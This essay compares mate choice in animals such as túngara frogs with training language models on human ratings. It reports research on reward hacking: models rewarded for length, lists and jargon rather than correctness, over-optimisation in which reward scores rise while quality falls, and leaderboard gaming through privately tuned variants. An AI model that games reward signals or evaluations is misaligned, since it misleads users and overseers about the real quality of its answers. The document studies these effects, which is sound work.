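# Chosen for how they look: sexual selection by mate choice and the training of language models on human ratings

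## What mate choice and training on ratings have in common

Sexual selection happens when some individuals leave more offspring than others of their own sex because they do better in the competition for mates. One form of it is mate choice, in which animals prefer some partners to others, and whatever heritable features the preferred partners share tend to spread. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, do something similar. People compare answers that a model has written, and training then makes the model more likely to write the sort of answer they preferred. A peahen looking at a peacock's train and a person reading an answer can't directly see what would make the choice a good one, such as the peacock's health or the answer's correctness. Biologists have several worked-out theories of what happens when choosers lack that information, and each implies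 something we can check in text that people have rated.

### Darwin's problem

Natural selection explains features that help an animal survive and raise young, but ornaments fitted the theory badly. In *To Asa Gray*, an April 1860 letter to the American botanist, Darwin admitted that the sight of a feather in a peacock's tail "makes me sick". *The Descent of Man* (1871) describes the male Argus pheasant, which has wing plumes so large that they prevent it from flying, and which displays them only when courting. Darwin proposed that females had preferred the more ornamented males for many generations. An ornament can spread even if it shortens its bearers' lives, as long as the extra matings more than make up for the lost years.

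*The definition of sexual selection* (Shuker and Kvarnemo, 2021) quotes Darwin's 1859 remark that an unsuccessful competitor for mates does not die but leaves few or no offspring. A male killed by a hawk after a single season may therefore have done much better than one that lived ten years without mating. Natural and sexual selection often oppose each other, as when predators catch the males with the biggest ornaments and so stop the ornaments from evolving to be any bigger. But the two can also favor the same males. Darwin thought the most vigorous males would often be the most successful with females too, and where that happens a biologist may be unable to tell which kind of selection produced a feature.

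Darwin wrote of females with a taste for beauty, and many contemporaries found the idea absurd. The modern definition of mate choice does not require such a taste. For Shuker and Kvarnemo, mate choice occurs whenever some feature of one sex's behaviour, body or physiology biases which members of the other sex mate or fertilise. Rosenthal and Ryan, in their 2022 review *Sexual selection and the ascent of women*, judge the evidence for mate choice overwhelming, in males as well as females. They point out that the chooser does not even need a brain, since the tissues of a flower can favour some pollen over other pollen. This looser definition helps the comparison with language models, because software that scores some texts above others can count as a chooser without having taste in the ordinary sense.

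Three terms apply to both mate choice and training on ratings. The display is what the chooser perceives and judges, such as a call, a tail, the wrapping of a gift or a paragraph. The chooser is whoever selects among displays. The hidden quality is what would benefit the chooser but can't be observed directly. Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace disagreed about how display and hidden quality relate. According to *Darwin Versus Wallace* (Davis and Arnocky, 2022), Darwin allowed that an ornament could become attractive for reasons that had little to do with its bearer's condition, while Wallace thought bright colours and large ornaments were reliable signs of vigour. The same disagreement arises over whether a chatbot's fluent, well-organised writing is a sign that the content is right.

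### How raters' picks change a model

A language model produces text by assigning a probability to every possible next word or word fragment and drawing from those probabilities. In its first and longest stage of training, it learns to predict text from the web and other sources, which makes it good at continuing a document but poor at answering people. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a large model at this stage that is prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produces the name, followed by unrelated facts about senators, gambling law and plant breeders. After further training, a comparable model replies with the name and the dates of the two terms.

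Part of that further training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers use people's preferences where there is no answer key. In the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert observes that nobody can look up which of two poems about a goldfish is better. Most people can say which they prefer even if they couldn't yet write a good one.

The method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT, but its standard recipe dates from InstructGPT, an earlier model that OpenAI built in 2022. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the procedure in detail. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote model answers for the system to imitate. Then came the choosing:

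1. The model writes two answers to the same request.
2. A rater reads both and picks one. (To save time, the InstructGPT raters ranked between four and nine answers at once; a ranking of nine yields 36 such pairs.)
3. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict the pick. It reads a request and an answer and returns a single number, the reward.
4. The language model answers fresh requests, the reward model scores the answers, and a training algorithm shifts the language model's probabilities towards answers that score highly.

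The numbers in the third step have a definite meaning. If answer A has reward r(A) and answer B has reward r(B), the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Two responses with equal rewards each have a predicted 50% chance of being picked. A lead of one unit raises that chance to about 73%, and a lead of two raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded picks as closely as possible. The fit is far from perfect, partly because people differ. In Ouyang and colleagues' work on InstructGPT, raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The reward models predicted about 72% of the picks of raters whose judgments they had learned from, and about 70% of other raters' picks. So a reward model predicted a rater's pick roughly as well as another rater would have. It also reduces everything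 a rater might care about, from accuracy to tone to length, to a single number.

No person looks at the answers in the fourth step. The immediate chooser is the reward model, which reflects raters' tastes only through the comparisons in its training data. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes between gathering all the comparisons beforehand and gathering new ones as the model changes. Raters can see a display that training has exaggerated, and turn against it, only if developers keep gathering comparisons. Most of the InstructGPT comparisons came from the model before reinforcement learning.

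Left to itself, step four would push the language model towards whatever text the reward model happens to score highest, including text that no rater would have liked. Developers therefore add a KL penalty (short for Kullback–Leibler, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another). The quantity that training maximises becomes

average reward − β × (distance of the model's probabilities from their starting values),

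where the developers choose β. Lambert derives what the ideal solution looks like: each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(reward/β). With β at 1, an answer that scores one unit above another gains on it by a factor of about 2.7. Halve β and the factor is about 7.4. The penalty thus slows the drift towards high-scoring text without regard to whether the drift is an improvement. An answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward, so training of this kind amplifies displays the model could already produce.

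The effect can be large. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of GPT-3, its untuned predecessor, which had 175 billion. Some hidden qualities also improved. In tasks such as summarising a supplied text, the InstructGPT models invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

### Tests, proofs and AI judges

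Lambert describes RLHF as one part of a longer training sequence, in which developers now also reward models for results that a program can check, such as a correct sum, code that passes its tests, or a proof that a proof-checker accepts. Tülu 3, an openly documented model from 2024, went through about a million worked examples, then about a million preference pairs, then a short round of reinforcement learning on some 10,000 problems with checkable answers. The developers of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model built for reasoning, instead ran long reinforcement learning on checkable problems and added reward models for general preferences only near the end.

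AI systems also do some of the judging. In Constitutional AI, which *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) summarises, a model criticises and revises its own answers against written principles, and those critiques replace much of the human comparison. Direct preference optimisation trains the language model on the preference pairs themselves, without a separate reward model, but the preferences still come from the same judges.

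In the terms used for animals, an AI judge is still a chooser, since it reads the display and forms a verdict. A test suite instead measures the hidden quality, or at least the part the tests cover, so an attractive layout doesn't improve the result. Lambert associates the preference stage largely with style and with subtle tastes that are hard to quantify. Theories of mate choice should apply best to that stage and to answers whose correctness nobody checks, and should explain much less about how a model learns to do arithmetic.

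### The correspondence

| | Mate choice | Training on ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Display | A call, a tail, a wrapped gift | The text of an answer |
| Chooser | A prospective mate | A rater, or a reward model that imitates raters |
| Hidden quality | Health, vigour, the contents of the gift | Correctness, real usefulness |
| What gets copied | Genes, through offspring | Tendencies to write certain text, through changed probabilities |
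| What limits exaggeration | Predators and other costs to survival | The KL penalty, checkable rewards, raters who tire of the display |

The two processes are least alike in copying, since an answer has no descendants and a reward model does not live with the answer it picks. Darwin compared mate choice to an intermediate case, in which people keep their most pleasing or useful domestic animals over a long period and change the breed without meaning to. Raters do much the same when they pick the better of two answers, one pair at a time, and the model's character changes as a result.

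### The Price equation

The common part of the two processes has an exact form. In 1970 George Price published an equation for how the average value of a trait changes in a population under selection:

change in mean trait = Cov(relative success, trait) + transmission term.

An animal's relative success is its number of offspring divided by the population's average. An answer's relative success is its probability after a training step divided by its probability before. In both cases the average is 1. The covariance, Cov, of relative success and a trait is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. It is the contribution of selection, and it is positive when individuals with more of the trait tend to do better.

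The transmission term measures how the trait changes as it passes from one round to the next. It is the average change between parent and offspring, weighted by each parent's number of offspring. If long-tailed fathers have sons with slightly shorter tails, the term is negative and can cancel some or all of the change produced by selection. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives the same equation for the training of language models and shows that the term is zero for any trait of the text itself. For example, an answer with a bulleted list contains that list whichever version of the model writes it.

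Suppose a model has four equally likely answers to a question, and a training step gives them relative success of 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4. Only the first two contain a bulleted list. Their probabilities rise from 0.25 each to 0.4 and 0.3, while the other two fall to 0.2 and 0.1, so the share of answers with a list rises by 0.2, from 0.5 to 0.7. This increase equals the covariance between relative success and having a list (scored 1 or 0). The average of their product is (1.6 + 1.2 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.7, and subtracting the product of their averages, 1 × 0.5, leaves 0.2.

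The calculation is the same whatever the reason the first two answers did well. Raters may like lists. Or the first two answers may have been correct and the others wrong, with the lists there by accident. This would be hitchhiking, in which a trait spreads because it occurs alongside what earns the reward. Separating the two explanations requires an intervention, such as adding a list to an answer without changing its content and seeing whether the ratings change. The equation also can't forecast the result of a training step, because the relative successes it uses are known only once the step is over. Soubki and colleagues, who checked it against small language models during training, treat it as a method of accounting.

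Every explanation requires the answers to vary. If all of them have lists, or none do, the covariance is zero and selection can't make lists more or less common. Darwin made the same point about animals when he called variability the necessary basis of selection.

Four mechanisms that can create and sustain a covariance between display and success matter for rated text. Biologists still debate how their main theories fit together, and *Inferred Attractiveness*, a 2023 paper on mate choice, notes that several of the processes could operate at once. Under sensory bias, choosers already had the preference for some unrelated reason, and the display exploits it. In a runaway, which the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher proposed, the display and the taste for it each strengthen selection on the other, so both grow until some disadvantage stops them. In honest signalling, a display correlates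 with the hidden quality well enough for choosers to gain by heeding it. Amotz Zahavi's handicap principle attributes this honesty to the burden of producing the display. In deception, a display imitates the signs of a hidden quality that is absent, and it succeeds as long as choosers cannot easily check.

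## The túngara frog's call: tastes older than the display

According to the sensory bias hypothesis, the taste existed before the display. Michael Ryan, a biologist at the University of Texas, built much of the case for it on the túngara frog, a small frog of the American tropics. Males gather in puddles at night and call while floating. Every call begins with a whine that falls from about 1,000 hertz to about 400 in roughly a third of a second. A male can then add one to seven chucks. Baugh, Hoke and Ryan (2012), in *Development of Communication Behaviour*, describe these as bursts about a tenth as long as the whine, with most of their energy above 1,500 hertz. The frog's name imitates a whine and two chucks, as Ryan explained in an interview that Sridhar published as *Revisiting Ryan et al. 1990* (2017).

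A whine alone will attract a female, but she is much more likely to approach a whine with a chuck. Ryan, Akre and colleagues (2019) measured this preference in *Nineteen Years of Consistently Positive and Strong Female Mate Preferences*. They caught females that had already paired with a male and put each one under a cone in a dark chamber, midway between two loudspeakers. The speakers took turns, one playing a synthetic whine and the other the same whine plus a chuck. After three minutes the researchers lifted the cone, and they counted a choice when the female came within 10 cm of a speaker. Between 1997 and 2015 they ran 5,123 tests on 2,464 females, who chose the whine with the chuck 4,404 times, or 86% of the time. That is about six to one, though biologists usually call the preference fivefold. In the formula that reward models use, an 86% preference corresponds to a score difference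 of about 1.8 units.

The preference hardly changed over the 19 years, which is at least 19 generations for a frog that seems to live about a year in the wild. It also doesn't depend on learning. According to Baugh and colleagues, females that grow up without hearing any calls respond normally as adults, and juveniles of both sexes approach the chuck long before they are ready to mate.

### Did the taste come first?

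In a frog's inner ear, the amphibian papilla responds to low frequencies and the basilar papilla to high ones. The túngara frog's whine mainly stimulates the amphibian papilla and its chuck mainly stimulates the basilar papilla, so a call with both parts stimulates more of the ear. Ryan and colleagues think this extra stimulation helps explain the chuck's appeal. Most of the frog's close relatives never chuck, but in all but one of the eight species examined, the basilar papilla is tuned much like the túngara frog's. The researchers argue that the ear's tuning came first and the chuck evolved to match it.

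Tuning alone doesn't show a preference, so Ryan and Stanley Rand tested females of *Engystomops coloradorum*, a relative whose males don't chuck. The females preferred their own males' call when the experimenters added túngara chucks to it (recounted in Tarano and Ryan 2002). If both species have the taste but only one has the chuck, the simplest explanation is that their common ancestor had the taste and the chuck evolved later, in one branch. This is the sensory bias hypothesis, which Ryan calls sensory exploitation. Under this hypothesis, a chuck can spread even if it doesn't indicate the male's health or genes. Ryan's first paper on the frog suggested that females might gain good genes through their choice, but he told Sridhar that there was still no evidence for this.

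Ron (2008), in *The evolution of female mate choice for complex calls in túngara frogs*, tested the history again with more species. He gave wild-caught females of three chuckless species, *E. coloradorum* among them, a choice between their own males' call and the same call with one chuck added. He then combined his results with those of earlier experiments:

| Frog | Do males chuck? | Females choosing the call with a chuck |
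|---|---|---|
| Túngara frog (*E. pustulosus*) | Yes | 3,135 of 3,662 (86%) |
| *E. petersi*, Yasuní population | Yes | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| *E. petersi*, Puyo population | No | 15 of 22 (68%) |
| *E. petersi*, La Selva population | No | 11 of 18 (61%) |
| *E. coloradorum* | No | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| *Physalaemus enesefae* | No | 12 of 27 (44%) |
| *E.* sp. D (unnamed species) | No | 6 of 19 (32%) |
| *E. randi* | No | 5 of 19 (26%) |

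Females showed a statistically significant preference for chucks only in the two species whose males chuck. *E. randi* females significantly preferred the call without one. Ron then used 500 plausible versions of a DNA-based family tree to estimate whether each ancestor had the taste for chucks. The common ancestor of the whole genus probably lacked it. A model in which the taste and the chuck evolve together also fitted the data better than one in which they evolve independently. We would expect that pattern under either runaway selection or honest signalling, whereas in the original account the taste arose long before the chuck.

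Much of the disagreement is about *E. coloradorum*. Both teams tested the same population but got different results. Ryan and Rand had added three chucks to the call, while Ron added one. Three chucks nearly double the energy of that species' call, one adds 29%, and frogs tend to prefer calls with more energy. Ron therefore suspects that the females in the first experiment were responding to the amount of added sound, not its form. A sample of 20 could easily miss a weak preference for a single chuck, but is unlikely to miss one as strong as the túngara frog's.

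But a liking for more sound would also be a taste older than the chuck, just a broader one, so the two sides partly disagree about how specific a pre-existing taste has to be. Ryan told Sridhar that his group had since added to the whine many artificial sounds that no male makes, and found that these would also make a male much more attractive. That fits a broad bias, although a taste that evolved alongside chucks might also be broad enough to include other sounds.

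The broad version also has problems. Ron measured how much of each call's energy falls in the basilar papilla's range and found more in the calls of most chuckless species than in the túngara frog's call with its chuck. If their plain whines already reach that organ, the chuck can't be attractive simply because it reaches it. And the *E. randi* females turned away from the extra stimulation.

Ron's reconstruction is less secure than his experiments. He had preference data for only half the species in the genus, and when he randomly assigned a preference or no preference to the untested species, the result for the common ancestor was ambiguous in all 20 attempts. The main analysis also counted the two chuckless populations of *E. petersi* as having no preference because neither result was significant by itself, although together 26 of their 40 females chose the chuck. A second method used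 the percentages directly and estimated that 81% of females preferred the chuck in the ancestor of the túngara frog's branch of the genus. If the chuck arose after that ancestor, the preference may have come first in that branch.

I would not rest the general hypothesis on this frog, then. 

Ron's results count heavily against a taste for chucks as old as the genus, and leave open a younger one in that single branch.

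### White dots

A study of birds avoids some of these difficulties because the taste it examines probably has a use outside mating. About a quarter of the 134 species of estrildid finches have white dots on their plumage, often in both sexes, and their common ancestor probably had none. The finches live mainly on seeds, but some also eat termites and other small pale invertebrates. In *Pre-existing visual preference for white dot patterns in estrildid finches*, Mizuno and Soma (2023) asked whether the birds look at white dots more than at other patterns, regardless of their own plumage.

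The researchers put 95 birds of 12 species, one at a time, in a cage with two printed sheets, one with white dots and one with white stripes, and counted how often each bird gazed at each sheet. Hungry birds directed about 61.5% of their gazes at the dots, and fed birds 56%, which was too close to half to rule out chance. Species with dotted plumage showed no significantly stronger preference for dots than species without it, as expected if the taste is older than the display. Ron found the opposite in frogs.

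The evidence is still thin. The estimated probability that the common ancestor had the hungry birds' preference is only 62%. Every bird was hungry on the first day and fed on the second, so the weaker response may reflect familiarity with the sheets as well as a full stomach. The experiment also measured only looking, and a finch that looks at dots because they resemble seeds might not choose a dotted mate.

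### Why males add so few chucks

Male túngara frogs use surprisingly few chucks, given how strongly females prefer calls that have one. Ryan and colleagues report that 83% of calls recorded in natural choruses have one chuck or none, although chucks take little energy to produce.

Part of the answer may lie in how females judge calls. In 2011 Karin Akre, Ryan and colleagues found that females compare numbers of chucks by ratio, as UT Austin News' *Females Can Place Limits on Evolution of Attractive Features in Males* reports. This is an example of Weber's law, that animals notice proportional differences more readily than absolute ones. Most people can see at a glance that six oranges are more than five, but not that 101 are more than 100. A second chuck doubles the number, a third raises it by half, and a sixth by only a fifth, so each added chuck helps the male less than the one before.

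Fringe-lipped bats, which find and eat calling males, also prefer calls with more chucks, and Akre's team found that they compare numbers of chucks by ratio, as females do. Each extra chuck therefore adds less danger as well as less appeal, and the team concluded that the females' perception limits the display and that predation probably doesn't. But a shrinking gain stops a male from adding chucks only when some drawback outweighs it, and if the danger shrinks at the same rate, that drawback must be something else. The 2019 paper, which Akre and Ryan both co-wrote, again attributed the limit to predators.

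Extra chucks may not be attractive in themselves. Larter and Ryan (2023), in *Female Preferences for More Elaborate Signals Are an Emergent Outcome*, offered females a choice between calls with one chuck and calls with three, and found no significant preference when no other call overlapped them. When another male's whine covered the first chuck of both calls, as often happens in a crowded pond, about 74% of females chose three chucks in two of the three versions of the test. The extra chucks seem to make it more likely that a female hears at least one.

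Females also weigh the chuck against distance and the risk of predation. In *Simulated Predation Risk Influences Female Choice in Túngara Frogs, Physalaemus pustulosus*, Bonachea and Ryan (2011) made the call with a chuck quieter, as if it came from farther away, and females no longer preferred it overall to a nearby whine. Adding the call of a large predatory frog also made the call with a chuck less attractive.

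Blood-sucking midges also home in on the calls, and males swat at them, which interrupts calling and sends ripples across the water. Leavell, Aparicio and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in sexual signals and defensive strategies elicits receiver-dependent shifts in attractiveness*, recreated this without live midges by playing recorded patterns of calling and swatting, ripples included, to 32 females and five bats. The rival was always an average male who gave one chuck per call and never swatted. The number of chucks had no detectable direct effect on either audience. Increasing the call rate by one standard deviation multiplied the odds that a female would choose the male by 2.6, and the odds for a bat by 1.4. Frequent swatting put females off. The estimate for chucks is too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect, and since the rival always had a chuck, the experiment provides little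 evidence about the strong preference for one chuck over none. It does suggest that a feature can dominate choices in a simple two-speaker test and matter much less when the chooser has more information.

### What sensory bias predicts for rated text

If sensory bias explains what raters reward, models should acquire features that people already favoured for reasons unrelated to chatbots. Someone who has learned at school and at work that long, orderly documents usually come from careful people may judge a chatbot's answers the same way. Votes on long and heavily formatted answers are an obvious place to look for this habit. The display can also appear faster in models than in frogs, which had to wait for a mutation, because a language model can write lists and headings before anyone rates it.

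Added length should help an answer less the longer the answer already is. Another hundred words double a hundred-word answer but lengthen a thousand-word answer by only a tenth, so raters who judge by ratio should care much less about the second addition. This part of the prediction is a weak test, since raters might tire of padding under any of the four mechanisms.

A stronger prediction is that models trained separately should end up with the same habits, because their raters share the same older tastes. Ron's problem with family trees applies here too, because two models that learned from the same ratings, or from each other's text, are like sister species, and a habit they share may have a single origin. A shared habit is stronger evidence of shared tastes when the models had different raters and different training text.

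The hypothesis of a shared older taste would be in doubt if people used to chatbots preferred answers with a certain feature to otherwise identical answers without it, while people who had read almost no chatbot text had no preference. The taste would then occur only where the display does, as in Ron's frogs, making it more likely that the two had developed together. The hypothesis would also be weaker if companies with separate raters and data kept producing models with opposite habits.

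## Long and heavily formatted answers: what voters and reward models favour

The best-known public record of which chatbot answers people like comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. The site was later renamed LMArena and is now called Arena, with more than 5 million monthly users by its own count. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one or declares a tie. Nobody checks the answers for correctness, so a vote reflects only one reader's impression of them.

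The site fits a Bradley–Terry model instead of counting wins, because a simple count would be unfair to models that happened to meet strong opponents. This is the formula that reward models use, but with a strength, β, for each language model instead of a reward for each answer. The site rescales these strengths for its published ratings, so that a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the time.

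### Style control

In August 2024 the site's operators, who then went by the name LMSYS, tried to separate what an answer contains from how it looks. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes their method, style control. For each contest it measures how far the two answers differ in length and in their numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. Each difference then gets a coefficient of its own alongside the models' strengths. With length alone, the formula becomes

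P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γz)),

where z is the gap in length and γ is its coefficient. If γ is positive, the calculation credits some of a long-winded model's wins to length and not to the model.

LMSYS divided the difference between the two lengths by their sum to get the gap, then rescaled it to make the features comparable. Before rescaling, answers of 20 and 40 tokens (words or word fragments) have a gap of 0.33, while answers of 500 and 520 tokens have a gap of 0.02. LMSYS built in something like Weber's law, the ratio rule that female túngara frogs follow when they compare numbers of chucks. This is a sensible choice, but it means the results can't show whether voters judge length by ratio.

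Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. One extra unit of length on the rescaled measure raises an answer's chance of winning an otherwise even contest from 50% to about 56%, equivalent to about 43 rating points. When LMSYS left length out of the calculation, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, probably because answers with lists also tend to be long.

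| Model | Ordinary rank | Controlling length | Controlling formatting | Controlling both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Three of these models tied for sixth place in the ordinary ranking but came fourth, eleventh and eighteenth with style control. ChatGPT-4o stayed first with style control, so its lead did not depend on length or layout.

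The formula includes a separate strength for each model, so the length coefficient doesn't simply reflect better models writing longer answers. But a model's longer answers may also be its better ones. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where explaining the steps could make an answer both longer and better. Votes collected in the ordinary way can't separate the effect of length from the effect of quality.

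The site repeated the analysis in April 2025, when Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emoji and tone to the list of features in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* They found a length coefficient of 0.238, almost the same as before. Answers in a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and emoji made almost no difference.

Voters elsewhere favour length to different degrees. *SciArena* (2025) reports a length coefficient of 0.141 for a voting site for questions about scientific literature, compared with 0.27 for contests with images and 0.33 for contests between models that search the web. SciArena also converts answers to a standard format, which may explain some of the difference.

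Citations are also part of the display. Voters in *Search Arena* (2025) preferred answers with more citations, and *SciArena* notes that citations could sway those voters whether or not they supported the claims. Readers of research answers seem choosier. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), human judges preferred a wider range of sources but fewer citations in total, and they marked down answers whose citations didn't match the reference list. Anyone who looks can see such a mismatch, so these judges were checking at least a little of the hidden quality.

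### Llama 4 and the private variants

In April 2025 Meta released a model called Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a rating of 1417 on the site, which put it second behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The programmer Simon Willison reported the ranking in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, then added a correction saying that the rating belonged to an "experimental chat version", not the model Meta had released.

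In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the site's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was a model customised "to optimize for human preference". They also published more than 2,000 of that version's contests and added the released version to the rankings. By 12 April it ranked 32nd, though the differences in score were often marginal (The Decoder, *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*, 2025).

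This is about the closest thing to a selection experiment in the public record, since Meta had tuned one version of Maverick for approval and released another. The tuning may also have made the answers more useful, so the 30-place gap between the two versions doesn't measure the effect of style alone. But style did contribute. Chen and colleagues found that the experimental version dropped in the rankings once they controlled for length, formatting and tone.

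Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) criticised the site more broadly in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Several of them worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on the site. They examined records of about two million contests and found that some companies had privately tested many unnamed variants and published a score only for the one they chose to release. Meta had tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, which a company can use to train its next model.

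Private testing can raise a score by luck alone. Every rating contains some random error, so the highest of several ratings is too high on average, even if the variants are equally good. Singh and colleagues showed this by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

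In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena pointed out that the error margins of the identical copies overlap, so the gap between them is ordinary noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that can pick the luckier of two scores benefits from this noise. LMArena's better argument is that new votes keep arriving after release and gradually remove the effect of luck. It put the advantage at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. The simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* suggests a much larger advantage, but the paper gives about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena also objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of the simulated scores themselves.

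Private testing also lets a company find the variant whose manner voters really prefer, an advantage that fresh votes do not remove. LMArena has called this kind of optimisation "a positive thing". It is positive if votes are a good guide to what users need, but much less so if voters are responding to length and layout.

Singh and colleagues also trained models on data from the site. When they raised the share of this data from zero to 70%, the models' win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as the judge. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model can learn to suit a particular judge, but weaker evidence about human votes.

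By late 2026 the site had adopted some remedies. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that since September 2025 a model tested anonymously before its release has been marked "preliminary" until it receives enough new votes. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires a company that makes a model available early on the site to confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. Companies may still test several variants in private. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena* (2026) notes that style control is now the default for the main text ranking. In August 2025, however, Arena switched it off for search answers, where style seemed to have different effects.

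Arena has also found that voters in one type of contest tend to favour whichever answer appears on the left, and it began correcting for this in May 2026. In June it launched a separate ranking for models that carry out tasks. This ranking draws on what users do afterwards, such as downloading a file or asking the model to try again, so it should be harder for a model to rank highly through layout alone.

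### Tastes that reward models share with people, and tastes of their own

A reward model learns from people's choices, so it may reproduce their preferences, exaggerate them or develop new ones by accident. To find out which, researchers can change one feature of an answer and compare which version people and reward models prefer. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues did this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) for length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user.

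They used 100 questions for each feature and had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate that feature. Because any rewriting also changes a text in other ways, they had the model rewrite the exaggerated version back into a plain one and compared the two rewrites. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. They then scored the same pairs with four reward models, all trained on one public collection of comparisons.

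The reward models chose the version with lists 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often. On jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs, which is worse than chance. They also preferred padded answers 60.1% of the time, and people often disagreed.

The training data may explain the difference. When only one of two answers contained a list, the original raters picked it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they picked it 54.4% of the time, a slight preference that the reward models turned into a strong one. This looks like hitchhiking in the reward models' training. If better answers happen to contain more technical words, a reward model may learn to score the words themselves highly.

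Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained the reward models with extra pairs in which the losing answer had the exaggerated feature. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length, and for lists it rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. Retraining helped most with features that the reward models favoured but people did not, and did some harm where people favoured the feature too.

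Reward models don't agree about length either. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a correct answer of about 171 words, an incorrect one of about 184, and a padded correct one of about 477. A reward model that ignored padding would pick the correct answer over the incorrect one equally often whether or not the correct answer was padded.

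None of the five did. The oldest, from 2023, was no better than chance at distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones of ordinary length, but it usually scored the correct answer higher once that answer was padded, because it was rewarding length. Several newer models had the opposite fault and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the bias towards length and had overcorrected.

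All five reward models penalised hedging. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers and left the rest unchanged. Every model scored wrong answers higher without the hedge than with it. When the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one dropped by an average of 22.6%. The experiment had no human judges, so it doesn't show whether the penalty came from human raters or arose in the reward models.

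*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists exclamation marks, as in "Sure!", among the features that can raise a reward. Fein and colleagues also found that rewards rise or fall slightly with how typical a text is of a particular language model. The correlations average only about 0.1, though some reach 0.2 to 0.4. The reward model may have learned to recognise that language model's style, or the style may include other features that the reward model rewards.

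### Over-optimisation

These errors matter more the harder developers train a language model to earn high rewards. Stiennon and colleagues saw this in 2020 when training models to summarise Reddit posts. At first, training against a reward model produced summaries that people liked better. With more training, the predicted scores kept rising but people liked the summaries less, until the reward model ranked summaries in the opposite order to people.

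Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the shape of this rise and fall in 2022. Asking people at every step would have cost too much, so a large reward model stood in for them. The researchers trained smaller reward models on its verdicts and then selected text that the smaller ones scored highly. One method was best-of-n sampling, which means writing n answers and keeping the one with the highest score. Under this method the true quality of the answers, as judged by the large model, followed

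gain in quality = d(a − bd),

where d is the square root of the KL distance from the starting model. The constant a sets how fast quality improves at first, and b sets how fast the small reward model's errors take over.

With a = 1 and b = 0.1, the gain peaks at 2.5 when d = 5 and falls back to zero at d = 10. Beyond d = 10, the chosen answers are worse than ones picked at random, even though their scores keep rising. Halving b moves the peak to d = 10 and doubles its height. These round numbers only illustrate the shape of the curve, since reaching d = 5 with best-of-n sampling would take roughly 200 billion answers.

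Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) later reduced the problem by scoring answers with several reward models at once, but the models shared some errors that a language model could still exploit. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found a similar decline under direct preference optimisation, which has no separate reward model to exploit.

When selection is weaker, any one bias can do little damage. Fein and colleagues found a way to subtract much of the length signal from a reward model's internal calculations, and tested it on mathematics problems with 64 candidate answers each, which corresponds to a d of about 1.8. Average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Length bias had therefore been lowering accuracy very little, perhaps because it had little scope to affect the choice among those 64 candidates.

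### Which tastes came first?

Reward models fit the sensory bias hypothesis almost automatically, because developers normally train them before the language model. If a reward model has acquired an accidental bias toward jargon, the bias is already there for the language model to exploit. How much language models exploit such biases is less clear. Fein and colleagues tested only the reward models and did not check whether the biases carried over to language models trained with them.

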